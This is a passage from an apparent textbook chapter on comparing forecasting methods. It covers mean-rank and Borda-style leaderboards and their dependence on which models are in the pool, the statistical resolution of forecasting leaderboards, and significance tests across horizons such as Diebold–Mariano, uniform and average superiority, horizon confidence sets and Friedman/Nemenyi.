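Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, which dates from 1781. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. If the tasks are the voters and the M models are the candidates, a model gets M − rank points from each task, and dividing its average points by M − 1 gives its win rate. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Arrow* that language-model leaderboards use both versions.

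### The case for ranks

Ranks have no units, so a forecaster can average them over electricity demand and hospital admissions without choosing a divisor to scale the errors. For a single forecast, the choice between absolute, squared and percentage error doesn't affect the ranks either, because all three put the models in the same order.

Ranks also limit the effect of a huge error. Suppose ten models forecast 100 series, and a software fault makes one model's forecast for one series a million times too high. The model's mean error is then useless for comparison, but its mean rank can worsen by at most 9/100 = 0.09.

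However, ranks still favour forecasts of the median. In the spare-part example, ranking the forecasts of 4, 2 and 1 by their errors for each possible outcome gives mean ranks of 2.33, 1.67 and 2.00, so the median forecast of 2 wins. The median can't lose more often than it wins against any other fixed forecast. If the other forecast is higher, for example, the median is closer to every outcome at or below the median, and these outcomes make up at least half of the probability. A shop that needs the mean should not choose forecasts by mean rank. The choice of error measure also matters again if the organisers average errors within each task before ranking.

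### Narrow wins and repeated votes

The main drawback of ranks is that they ignore how much the models' errors differ. Suppose model A has an error of 10 at eleven horizons and 30 at the twelfth, while model B has an error of 10.1 at the first eleven and 10 at the twelfth. A has the better mean rank, 1.08 against 1.92, but its errors add up to 140 and B's to 121.1. A firm whose losses are proportional to forecast error should choose B.

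In the shop's second year, the drift model and the naive forecast each had the smaller error in six of the twelve months, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. The tied ranks don't reflect the margins, which total 36 units in the naive forecast's six better months and only 26 in the drift model's.

In practice, keeping the sizes of the differences between models often changes the ranking little. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) ranked models on 101 data sets, first by mean rank and then by mean standardized score, which is the number of standard deviations between a model's score and the average model's score on each data set. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.97. The tasks were predictions from tables of data, not forecasts over several horizons, but Cerqueira and colleagues also found that average rank and average error selected forecasting models about equally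 well.

Counting wins also treats related results as independent, even when the horizons are not grouped into nested bands. If two equally good methods differ only by noise that is independent across horizons, one of them will win at all five horizons 6% of the time. If the noise at any two horizons has a correlation of 0.5, this happens 33% of the time. With twelve horizons, the probabilities are 0.05% and 15%. Winning at every one of a set of neighbouring horizons is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of wins suggests.

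Benchmark designers can reduce this problem before they rank the models. Shchur and colleagues avoid using the same data set at several horizons, because the resulting tasks are correlated and add little information. Landsgesell and colleagues average the results from different parts of a data set, so that each data set contributes one rank.

### Ranking averages and then averaging the ranks

Some comparisons average the errors, rank the averages, and then average the ranks. This can combine both faults, as it does with the shop's data. Over the eleven nested bands from 1–2 to 1–12, the drift model has a mean rank of 1.09, against 1.91 for the naive forecast. The drift model ranks better despite its larger total error because the bands count its early wins repeatedly and the ranks don't reflect the size of the errors.

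The M6 competition averaged ranks from two different tasks. As Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, explain, teams worked with 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve four-week rounds. In each round they gave the probability that each asset's return would fall into each fifth of the hundred, and they also chose a portfolio. The organisers averaged each team's forecasting score over all assets and rounds and ranked the teams. They ranked the portfolios separately, by return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The overall score was

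overall score = (forecasting rank + investment rank) / 2

The organisers describe this as giving the two tasks equal importance. But one place can represent a tiny difference in performance where teams are close together and a large one where they are far apart. Of the 163 teams eligible for the full-year prizes, 15 submitted the benchmark portfolio, which held all the assets equally. A team that did slightly better than the benchmark therefore finished at least 16 places ahead of a team that did slightly worse, a gap of at least 8 points in the overall score. If those 15 teams had not entered, the same two portfolios could have been one place apart.

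The two ranks also measured largely separate things. Among the 163 teams, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both, about as many as would be expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. A team can earn a good overall score by doing fairly well at both tasks, as the organisers intended, but that score is not a more reliable measure of forecasting ability than the forecasting score alone.

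### How a third model changes the order

A model's mean rank depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose model A beats model B at three of five horizons and B beats A at the other two. A's mean rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A places first. Then model C is added, and it comes last at the three horizons A won and between B and A at the other two. A's mean rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now places ahead of A even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

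| Model | Rank at horizons 1–3 | Rank at horizons 4–5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C joins | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now ranks ahead of A, although neither model's forecasts have changed and A still beats B at three of the five horizons. The order of their win rates also reverses, because A's stays at 60% while B's rises from 40% to 70%.

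On each task, the gap between A's and B's ranks is one plus the number of models that finish between them, and mean rank weights each win by that gap. After C joins, B's two wins count double, so B gains four places in total and A gains three.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, point out that researchers can create this effect by entering weaker versions of their own model. Suppose a new model beats an established one on four data sets out of ten. If only these two are ranked, the new model's mean rank is 1.6 and the established model's is 1.4, so the established model leads. The researchers then add three weaker versions of the new model. On the four data sets where the new model wins, these versions finish between it and the established model, and on the other six they finish below both. The new model's mean rank stays at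 1.6, but the established model's worsens to 2.6, so the new model now leads.

The other models in the pool can also make a difference between two models look statistically significant. In another example from Benavoli and colleagues, A and B each win on ten of twenty data sets by the same margin, so a direct comparison shows no difference. With three other models in the pool, A's mean rank is 4 and B's is 2.5, a significant difference under the usual test for mean ranks. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two models being compared.

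### Arrow's condition and its critics

The economist Kenneth Arrow made protection from this kind of interference one of his conditions for a voting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that this condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the comparison of any two candidates to depend only on the voters' preferences between those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, any rule that meets this condition and turns every possible set of rankings into a coherent overall ranking must either sometimes override a unanimous preference or always follow a single voter.

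*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks that use only ranks. The theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, but those need scores that are comparable across tasks. In 18 existing benchmarks of both types, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant. With mean ranks, such shifts require tasks to rank models differently, because if A beats B on every task, adding another model cannot reverse their order.

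Gordienko and colleagues combined rankings of language models by accuracy, response time and output length. On questions about world history, they ranked 15 models and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. With only three rankings to combine, a small change in the ranks can easily alter the overall order, so forecasting comparisons with many tasks may be more stable.

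Comparing each pair of models by majority across horizons would remove the influence of other models, but the results can form a cycle. If the orders at three horizons are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two horizons to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in the same language-model data.

They also show when cycles cannot occur. One sufficient condition is that the models can be placed along a line so that every voter has one best model and its ranking worsens steadily on either side. Forecast horizons sometimes meet this condition. In the earlier autoregression, suppose each model multiplies the last value by a different constant c. The expected squared error at horizon h is

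(c − 0.8ʰ)² + 1 − 0.8²ʰ

It rises steadily as c moves away from 0.8ʰ in either direction, so majority comparisons over the horizons cannot form a cycle. They can form one when the models differ in more than one respect.

Maskin argues in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. He proposes a weaker condition and shows that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies it along with some common requirements.

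The argument is much weaker for forecasts. A voter's strength of preference is hard to observe, so the number of candidates the voter ranks between two others may be a useful clue to it. Forecasters can measure the difference between two models' errors directly, and the number of models ranked between them is a poor substitute, especially when anyone can add several versions of the same model.

A forecaster can count wins without depending on the pool of models by using the percentage of the time each model beats one fixed benchmark. This gives a coherent order that adding models cannot change, but it ignores the size of the wins and losses. It also does little to separate two good models that both beat the benchmark almost every time.

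### The resolution of a leaderboard

Pool dependence is a practical problem for public leaderboards of pretrained forecasting models because they keep accepting new entries. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) examined six of these leaderboards in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* with Vernier, a tool that uses only a leaderboard's published scores.

Sikder and Pillutla's main example is GIFT-Eval, which listed 128 entries on 7 September 2026 and sorted them by mean rank on the MASE. It ranks every entry on 97 configurations, each a data set at one sampling frequency and forecast horizon. The configurations come from only 28 data sets, four of which supply eight each. Results from the same data set tend to be correlated, so Sikder and Pillutla treat the data sets, rather than the configurations, as independent.

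They define the resolution of a comparison as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. With GIFT-Eval's 28 data sets, this is about three times the standard error of the difference. For instance, the mean ranks of the top two entries were 4.25 places apart with a standard error of 3.05, so the resolution was 9.3 places, more than twice the gap.

A leaderboard's resolution is the median over the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten. For GIFT-Eval, the resolution was 6.8 places, while the median gap between neighbours was 0.91. The whole top ten spanned 11.0 places, less than twice the resolution. The test found a significant difference between only one pair of neighbours, ninth and tenth, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

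Adding data sets would help slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. Sikder and Pillutla calculate that detecting the median gap would take 1,342 data sets, 48 times the current number. Limiting the comparison to one range of horizons does not help. When they ranked the models separately on ten subsets of GIFT-Eval, including its short, medium and long horizons, they could not separate any neighbouring pair, and the leader changed in three subsets.

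All but one of the other leaderboards gave similar results. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the typical gap is too small to resolve, and the counts of separated pairs were made before any correction.

| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution divided by median gap | Neighbouring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| fev-bench-mini | 15 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
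| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, each series separate | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

Whether BOOM can distinguish models separated by its typical gap depends on how independent its series are. If series from the same domain share many of their unexpected movements, the last row is the better estimate, and BOOM cannot distinguish such models either.

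The published order is exact for the 97 configurations, but resolution matters to someone who wants to know which model will do better on other, similar data. The calculation treats the data sets as a random sample from a wider population, which they are not, so the resolution could be too optimistic for very different data.

### Reversals caused by other entries

Sikder and Pillutla then replayed the history of four leaderboards to run what they call the bystander test. At each update, they took the entries already in the top ten whose own files had not changed and counted the pairs that swapped order.

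| Leaderboard | Updates | Updates with a reversal | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| fev-bench | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| TIME | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 226 | 31 | 43 |

All 43 reversals occurred under mean rank or win rate, which are pool-dependent rules. Pool-independent rules, such as the geometric mean of relative errors, cannot produce reversals, because each entry's score uses only its own errors and those of a fixed benchmark. Visitors did not see every reversal, because TIME sorts its main table by a geometric mean and its 13 reversed pairs come from a separate column of mean ranks.

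One GIFT-Eval update reversed the order of three entries completely. When three unrelated entries arrived on 7 September 2026, the mean ranks changed as follows:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 |

The update changed which entry could be advertised as ranking higher, but the gaps before and after it were both far smaller than 6.8 places, so the data did not support either order.

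Adding a near-copy of an existing model can change the ranking, just as adding a new model can. Sikder and Pillutla duplicated each of the 128 entries, one at a time, making every error in the copy larger by one part in a million. The top ten changed order in 42 cases.

By 13 November, GIFT-Eval had 170 entries, its resolution had worsened to 17.3 places, and the median gap had shrunk to 0.48. New entries can finish between two older ones on some data sets, which makes the differences in rank larger and more variable without adding any data to test them on.

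Switching to a pool-independent rule prevents the reversals but does not make close models distinguishable. Under the geometric mean, GIFT-Eval's resolution was still 11 times the median gap. Such a rule also gives less protection against extreme results than ranks do. Sikder and Pillutla found that, for the typical pair in the top ten, the data set that contributed most to the uncertainty in the comparison accounted for 61% of it under the geometric mean and 31% under mean rank. Their main test gave false alarms about 16% of the time under the geometric mean instead of 5%, so they used a different test for that rule.

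The choice of rule can greatly change an individual model's position. One GIFT-Eval entry was 43rd by mean rank and 7th by the geometric mean.

Differences in how developers run their models add uncertainty that the resolution does not include. Sikder and Pillutla ran four open models on 70 of the configurations, first with the history length recommended in GIFT-Eval's examples and then with only the last 512 observations. The shorter history raised the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by 15.3% each and of Moirai-2.0 by 6.2%, but had no clear effect on Chronos-Bolt. On the same configurations, the errors of the top ten models differed by only 11.8%. Both 15.3% estimates are imprecise, with intervals that start near 4%. No leaderboard records how much history each model received.

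### Tiers instead of places

Sikder and Pillutla propose that leaderboards group entries into tiers. The top tier contains the first entry and every entry that a test cannot distinguish from it. On GIFT-Eval, the top tier has three entries under mean rank. Under the geometric mean, it has 17 with the main test and 16 with the more reliable one.

The difference affects which model a forecaster can justify using. All ten entries at the top of GIFT-Eval are systems that select or combine several forecasting models for each series, and nine are listed without code for reproducing their results. The leading tier under the geometric mean also includes TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model that anyone can download, but the leading tier under mean rank excludes it. A forecaster who needs to run the model themselves could therefore justify choosing TimesFM-3 under the geometric mean.

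Entries in the same tier may not be equally good. With few data sets, even a large difference may be impossible to establish, so a test with little power puts many entries in the same tier. The order within a tier can also mislead, because some pairs are easier to separate than others. On GIFT-Eval, the test separated ninth from tenth, whose average ranks differed by 1.33, but not first from second, whose average ranks differed by 4.25, because the difference between ninth and tenth varied much less across data sets.

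## Testing whether the winner is better at every horizon or on average

Even if two methods are equally good, their average errors on a finite test will almost certainly differ, so one will rank first by luck. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one observed. With several horizons, forecasters also have to decide whether to test for a lead at every horizon or only on average. A method that is better on average over 18 months may still be worse at forecasting three months ahead.

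### The Diebold–Mariano test

Most of these tests start from the loss difference between two methods. For a forecast of period t at a fixed horizon, this is

d(t) = L(e₁(t)) − L(e₂(t))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two methods' errors and L is the error measure, such as squared error. A positive difference means that method 2 did better. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, test whether the true average difference is zero, using

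DM = √T × d̄ / ω̂

T is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the mean loss difference, and ω̂² estimates the long-run variance of the loss differences, allowing for correlation between successive ones. If the methods are equally accurate and T is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The forecast errors can be non-normal, biased, or correlated between the two methods.

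Successive differences are correlated at long horizons because, as in the wholesaler's test, the forecasts overlap. If each twelve-month error is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks of equal variance, errors j months apart share 12 − j of them and have a correlation of (12 − j)/12, which reaches zero at twelve months. More generally, the errors of the best possible h-step forecast are uncorrelated once they are h periods apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore include covariances up to h − 1 periods apart:

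ω̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the variance of the loss differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart.

Suppose the wholesaler's 49 twelve-step forecasts have a mean loss difference of 20, with a standard deviation of 60. If the differences were independent, DM would be 7 × 20 / 60 = 2.33, which is significant. If instead differences j months apart have a correlation of ((12 − j)/12)², as squared errors do when they share normally distributed shocks, then ω̂ is 170 rather than 60, and DM is 0.82, which is not significant.

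In short tests, the estimated variance tends to be too small, and the test finds too many significant differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√((T − h)(T − h + 1)) / T

and comparing the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For the wholesaler's 60 one-step errors, the factor is 0.99 and hardly matters. For the 49 twelve-step errors it is 0.77, which lowers the statistic from 0.82 to 0.63. For the 13 twelve-step errors in the final test period it is 0.11, so even a large lead would rarely be significant.

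With so few forecasts, the estimate of ω² can be negative, because the estimated covariances can outweigh the variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated six-step forecasts and found negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with 8. Treating a negative estimate as zero, as Diebold and Mariano had suggested, makes any difference between the methods significant. In the simulations, the best alternative was a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses a variance estimate that cannot be negative and adjusts the critical values to match. Several published studies have applied the standard test to fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more.

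The test also works less well when the methods' relative accuracy changes over time, because the estimate of ω² then includes part of that change as noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that this makes false alarms too rare and can make real differences harder to detect.

For estimated models, Clark and McCracken point out that a test of accuracy at the true parameter values can favour a larger model over a smaller one that it contains, even though the smaller one had the lower mean squared error in the hold-out. Such a result suggests that the extra variables matter, but not that a forecaster should use them yet. (Diebold would rather answer questions about models with full-sample tests.)

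### Why separate tests find false winners

A forecaster with 18 horizons could run a Diebold–Mariano test at each one. If the two methods are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. Tests at different horizons are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but it is still about 40% if the correlation between any two of the statistics is 0.5.

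Comparing models separately at each horizon can also mislead. Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, notes that with enough horizons, even the true model will probably lose to a wrong one at some horizon. For example, he compares direct and iterated forecasts of production workers' earnings at horizons from 2 to 24 months. Direct forecasts did better at most horizons, but the difference was significant at only six, and iterated forecasts did better at another six, so a reader could cite the results in favor of either method.

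Testing each horizon at the 5%/18 = 0.28% level, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. However, it makes real differences harder to find, especially when the horizons are correlated. It also leaves open what the forecaster wants to know:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is one method better at a horizon chosen in advance? | Diebold–Mariano |
| Is one method better at every horizon? | Uniform superiority |
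| Is one method better on a weighted average of horizons? | Average superiority |
| Which methods remain credible at each horizon? | Horizon confidence set |
| Do many methods differ across many series? | Friedman, then Nemenyi or multiple comparisons with the best |

### Uniform and average superiority

Let μ(h) be method 1's expected loss minus method 2's at horizon h, so that it is positive if method 2 is better. In Quaedvlieg's terms, method 2 has uniform superior predictive ability if the smallest μ(h) is above zero. It has average superior predictive ability if Σ w(h)μ(h) is above zero, where the weights w(h) add up to 1. Uniform superiority implies average superiority with any positive weights, but the reverse is not true.

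The two test statistics are

t(uniform) = the smallest value of √T × d̄(h) / ω̂(h) over all horizons

t(average) = √T × Σ w(h)d̄(h) / ζ̂

The first statistic is the lowest Diebold–Mariano statistic across the horizons. The second is a Diebold–Mariano statistic for the weighted average of the loss differences, and ζ̂² is the long-run variance of that average. Quaedvlieg weights the horizons equally in his applications, but a retailer could weight each horizon by the share of stock it buys at that horizon.

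Quaedvlieg finds critical values with a block bootstrap. He draws random blocks of successive forecast periods, keeping all the horizons together, and joins them into an artificial sample as long as the original. Then he subtracts the original mean differences, so that neither method has an advantage, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this 999 times shows how large the statistic can get by chance. The theory covers models that the forecaster fits once or refits on a fixed-length window, but not models refitted on an expanding window.

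Quaedvlieg applied both tests to 170 of the US macroeconomic series that Marcellino and colleagues had used to compare direct and iterated forecasts. Separate tests at each horizon gave unstable results. For autoregressions with four lags, they favoured iterated forecasts in almost half of the series at 19 months but only about 30% at 20 months. Over all horizons from 2 to 24 months, the average test favoured iterated forecasts in 50% to 70% of the series, depending on how he chose the lags, while the uniform test favoured them in about 20%.

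Adding horizons can make a test less powerful. If method 2's advantage stays constant while the differences become noisier at longer horizons, each extra horizon adds more noise than evidence. In one such simulation, the uniform test detected the better method less than half as often with 20 horizons as with one. In practice, a method's advantage often grows with the horizon too, in which case extra horizons can help.

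### The dispute over the uniform test

The bootstrap critical values for the uniform test can be negative, so a method can pass as better at every horizon even though it did worse at one of them. This happened with the ratio of inventories to sales in manufacturing and trade, where iterated forecasts did better at every horizon except 24 months. Quaedvlieg explains that, with 23 horizons, one bad result is quite likely to be due to chance.

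Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that this reasoning gives the test the wrong error rate. The claim being tested, that method 2 is better at every horizon, is false if the methods are equally good at all horizons. It is also false if they tie at one horizon and method 2 is far better at the rest, but Quaedvlieg's critical values allow only for the first case.

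Suppose there are ten horizons with independent statistics. If the methods tie at all ten, the lowest statistic exceeds −0.65 only 5% of the time, so Quaedvlieg's method would set the critical value near −0.65. Now suppose the methods tie at one horizon and method 2 is far better at the other nine. The lowest statistic will then almost always be the one from the tied horizon, which follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds −0.65 about 74% of the time. The test would therefore falsely find uniform superiority in about 74% of samples instead of 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two statistics, the critical value is about 0.25 and the false-alarm rate is still 40%.

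Monschang and colleagues prove that the correct critical value in large samples comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Method 2 must therefore pass a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at every horizon. This needs no correction for the number of tests, because one lucky result is not enough to pass. In their simulations, the corrected test's error rate stayed at 5% however many horizons they used, while the original test's rose steeply.

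The corrected test is hard to pass, even for a method that is better at every horizon. Suppose method 2 is better at all 18 horizons by enough that a test at any one horizon would detect it 80% of the time. Method 2 would pass all 18 tests only 2% of the time if the tests were independent, and about 29% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.5. Failing the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that a method is worse at some horizon.

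The new critical values also remove an odd result. For one bond yield, Quaedvlieg found direct forecasts uniformly superior over many ranges of horizons where they were not significantly better on average. This can't happen if both tests use the same critical value and the same kind of variance estimate. The standard error of an average is never larger than the average of the standard errors, so the test statistic for the average is at least as large as the smallest statistic for a single horizon whenever that smallest one is positive.

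Monschang and colleagues retested the four series that Quaedvlieg had used as illustrations. For the inventory ratio and an interest rate, the advantage of iterated forecasts was significant only at the two-month horizon and disappeared once they added longer horizons. For employment and the bond yield, neither method was uniformly superior over any range. They go too far in interpreting the negative statistic for employment as a sign that direct forecasts were better. The statistic is a minimum across horizons, so a negative value means only that direct forecasts did better at one or more of them. For employment, iterated forecasts were slightly worse at two months but significantly better at thirteen consecutive horizons from ten months onward.

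The 2023 working paper calls Quaedvlieg's uniform results "statistically invalid". The abstract of the published version, by Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026), omits that judgement and describes the application as replicating and extending earlier studies. It would be fairer to call the comparison inconclusive, because the retest removes the evidence that iterated forecasts are better at every horizon but does not show that they aren't. The objection does not apply to the average test, so there is still good evidence that iterated forecasts were better on average for at least half of the series.

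### Which models survive at each horizon

Neither test is much use if one method is better at short horizons and the other at long ones. The uniform test will find no winner, and the average test may choose a method that is clearly worse at the horizon someone needs. Fosten and Gutknecht (2021), in *Horizon confidence sets*, instead test which models to keep at each horizon. With two models, their procedure works as follows:

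1. Keep both models at every horizon.
2. Calculate the loss difference at each horizon and find the largest in absolute value.
3. Use a block bootstrap to find how large that maximum would be if the models were equally good at every horizon still under comparison.
4. If the observed maximum is larger than the critical value, eliminate the worse model at that horizon only.
5. Repeat with the remaining horizons, and stop when the largest difference is no longer significant.

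The critical value accounts for the search over horizons because it is for the largest of all the differences. In simulations of two equally good models with 500 forecasts at four horizons, the procedure rejected the null hypothesis 10% of the time, as intended, compared with 20% when each horizon was tested separately. The procedure was less reliable with 100 forecasts at two horizons, rejecting the null hypothesis 16% to 19% of the time.

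Fosten and Gutknecht applied it to nowcasts of US gross domestic product (GDP), which estimate growth in a quarter before the official figure appears. They compared a simple autoregression with a factor model, which summarises the common movement of 25 economic series and is similar to one the New York Fed uses. They used both models to predict growth in 103 quarters and updated each prediction every ten days, from day 10 to day 110 after the quarter began. The horizon here is the date of the update, and later updates use more data.

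| Quantity | Result by squared error |
|---|---|
| GDP, consumption, imports | Both models survive at every date |
| Investment | Only the factor model survives after the second month |
| Government spending | Only the autoregression survives after the second month |
| Exports | The factor model drops out at a few early dates |

With absolute errors, the procedure eliminated fewer models for investment and government spending. When Fosten and Gutknecht instead tested each date separately using squared errors, the results for GDP made little sense. The test eliminated the autoregression at the second and third dates and the factor model at the fifth, although the two models' errors were nearly equal at every date.

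These results are less firm than they appear in the table. Fosten and Gutknecht used a 75% confidence level, so a false elimination is much more likely than in a test at the 5% level. They also didn't divide the loss differences by their standard errors, so dates with noisy differences influence the critical value most, which can hide a small but steady advantage at another date. When both models survive, they may be equally good, or the data may not be informative enough to separate them.

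Fosten and Gutknecht argue that someone who needs a nowcast on a particular date should want the best method for that date, not one that does well on average. That is the right goal, but choosing the model with the best average accuracy can still be the best way to achieve it, as Fildes and Petropoulos often found when the record at a single horizon was noisy. A horizon confidence set helps a forecaster decide between the two approaches. If one model has been excluded from the set at the horizon of interest, the forecaster has a reason to ignore its good average. If both models remain, the forecaster can average their forecasts, as Fosten and Gutknecht suggest, or use evidence from other horizons.

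### Many models and many series

A competition with thousands of series and one forecast origin needs different tests, because a Diebold–Mariano test uses many forecasts of the same series. The usual approach starts with mean ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the mean ranks of M models over N series differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = 12N / (M(M + 1)) × Σ (mean rank − (M + 1)/2)²

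If the models are equally good, their mean ranks should be close to (M + 1)/2, and the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose four models have mean ranks of 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.0 over 30 series. The statistic is 18 × 0.74 = 13.3, well above the 5% critical value of 7.8, so at least two models differ.

The Nemenyi test then shows which pairs differ. Two models are significantly different if the gap between their mean ranks is larger than

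critical difference = q × √(M(M + 1) / (12N))

where q is the value that the range of M independent standard normal variables exceeds 5% of the time. For four models q is 3.63, so the critical difference over 30 series is 0.86. The first model is significantly better than the third and fourth. The second is not significantly different from any of the others, so the test does not sort the models into clean groups.

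Multiple comparisons with the best show only which models could be the best. In the version that forecasters commonly use, each model gets an interval that extends half the critical difference on either side of its mean rank. Models whose intervals do not overlap the leader's are significantly worse. In the example, the leader's interval runs from 1.47 to 2.33 and the second model's from 1.87 to 2.73, so the second could still be the best. The third model's interval starts at 2.37, just above the end of the leader's, so the third is significantly worse.

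The critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of series. With 24 methods, it is about 3.5 places on the 111 series that every method forecast in the M-Competition, but slightly less than one place on the 1,428 monthly series in the M3-Competition. These figures assume that the series are independent. Counting 18 horizons of one series as 18 separate tasks would make the critical difference about a quarter as large without adding nearly that much evidence. Forecasters should therefore average the errors within each series before ranking, or test each horizon separately and correct for the number of tests. Like mean ranks, the results also depend on which other models are in the pool.

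The organisers of the M3-Competition based their conclusions on descriptive statistics alone. In *The M3 competition*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) used multiple comparisons to test each method against the best and against the average method. They found that the methods differed significantly in accuracy. But they questioned two of the organisers' conclusions, that combining forecasts reduces errors and that the best method depends on the error measure.

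Armstrong objected in *Significance tests harm progress in forecasting* (2007), arguing that both original conclusions were correct and that forecasters should report effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications instead of significance tests. He was right that a non-significant result in one competition does not refute a finding that other studies support. But that is a reason to interpret the tests more carefully, and confidence intervals rest on much the same calculations.

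### Statistical and practical significance

A model's lead in accuracy can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In a short test, a lead large enough to save a firm a lot of money can also fail to reach significance. Forecasters can see the size of a lead and its uncertainty by plotting the percentage reduction in error at each horizon with a confidence band.

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, show how to construct simultaneous bands. In large samples, a 90% simultaneous band contains the true reductions at all horizons at once at least 90% of the time. An ordinary band has this coverage only for each horizon separately, so it is much more likely to miss the true reduction at one or more horizons. Pohle and colleagues resample blocks of forecast scores to allow for correlation over time. For time series, they recommend slightly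 wider, Bonferroni-corrected bands, because estimates of uncertainty tend to be too small when scores are strongly correlated.

One application compared two models that forecast the probabilities of different values of US growth, inflation and interest rates, one with parameters that changed over time and the other with constant parameters. The model with changing parameters scored 15% better at the first horizon, and its advantage shrank gradually at longer horizons but stayed positive. The simultaneous band for this advantage excluded zero only up to the third quarter. An ordinary band that ignored correlation over time was far narrower and greatly understated the uncertainty.

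Their other application compared weather forecasts for Europe in 2022 at 31 horizons, six hours apart. Pangu-Weather is an AI model that predicts a single value, so Pohle and colleagues used a statistical method called EasyUQ to turn its predictions into probabilities. For temperature up to about 100 hours ahead, this combination was significantly better at the 10% level than the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Beyond 150 hours, the physics-based forecasts were more accurate. A weather service could use this result to choose a different system for each range, but a single test of the average would not support that choice.

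Whether an improvement is worth having depends on the cost of switching. Pohle and colleagues suggest that someone might adopt a new method for a 10% improvement over a simple benchmark, while 1% might not justify the effort. Suppose the wholesaler calculates that a new system must reduce errors by at least 5% to pay for itself. If the confidence interval runs from 1% to 3%, the improvement is statistically significant, but the wholesaler should keep its old system. If the interval runs from −4% to 20%, the result is inconclusive, and a longer trial may be worth its cost. The wholesaler should set the 5% threshold before the test and apply it to data that was not used to choose the new system.
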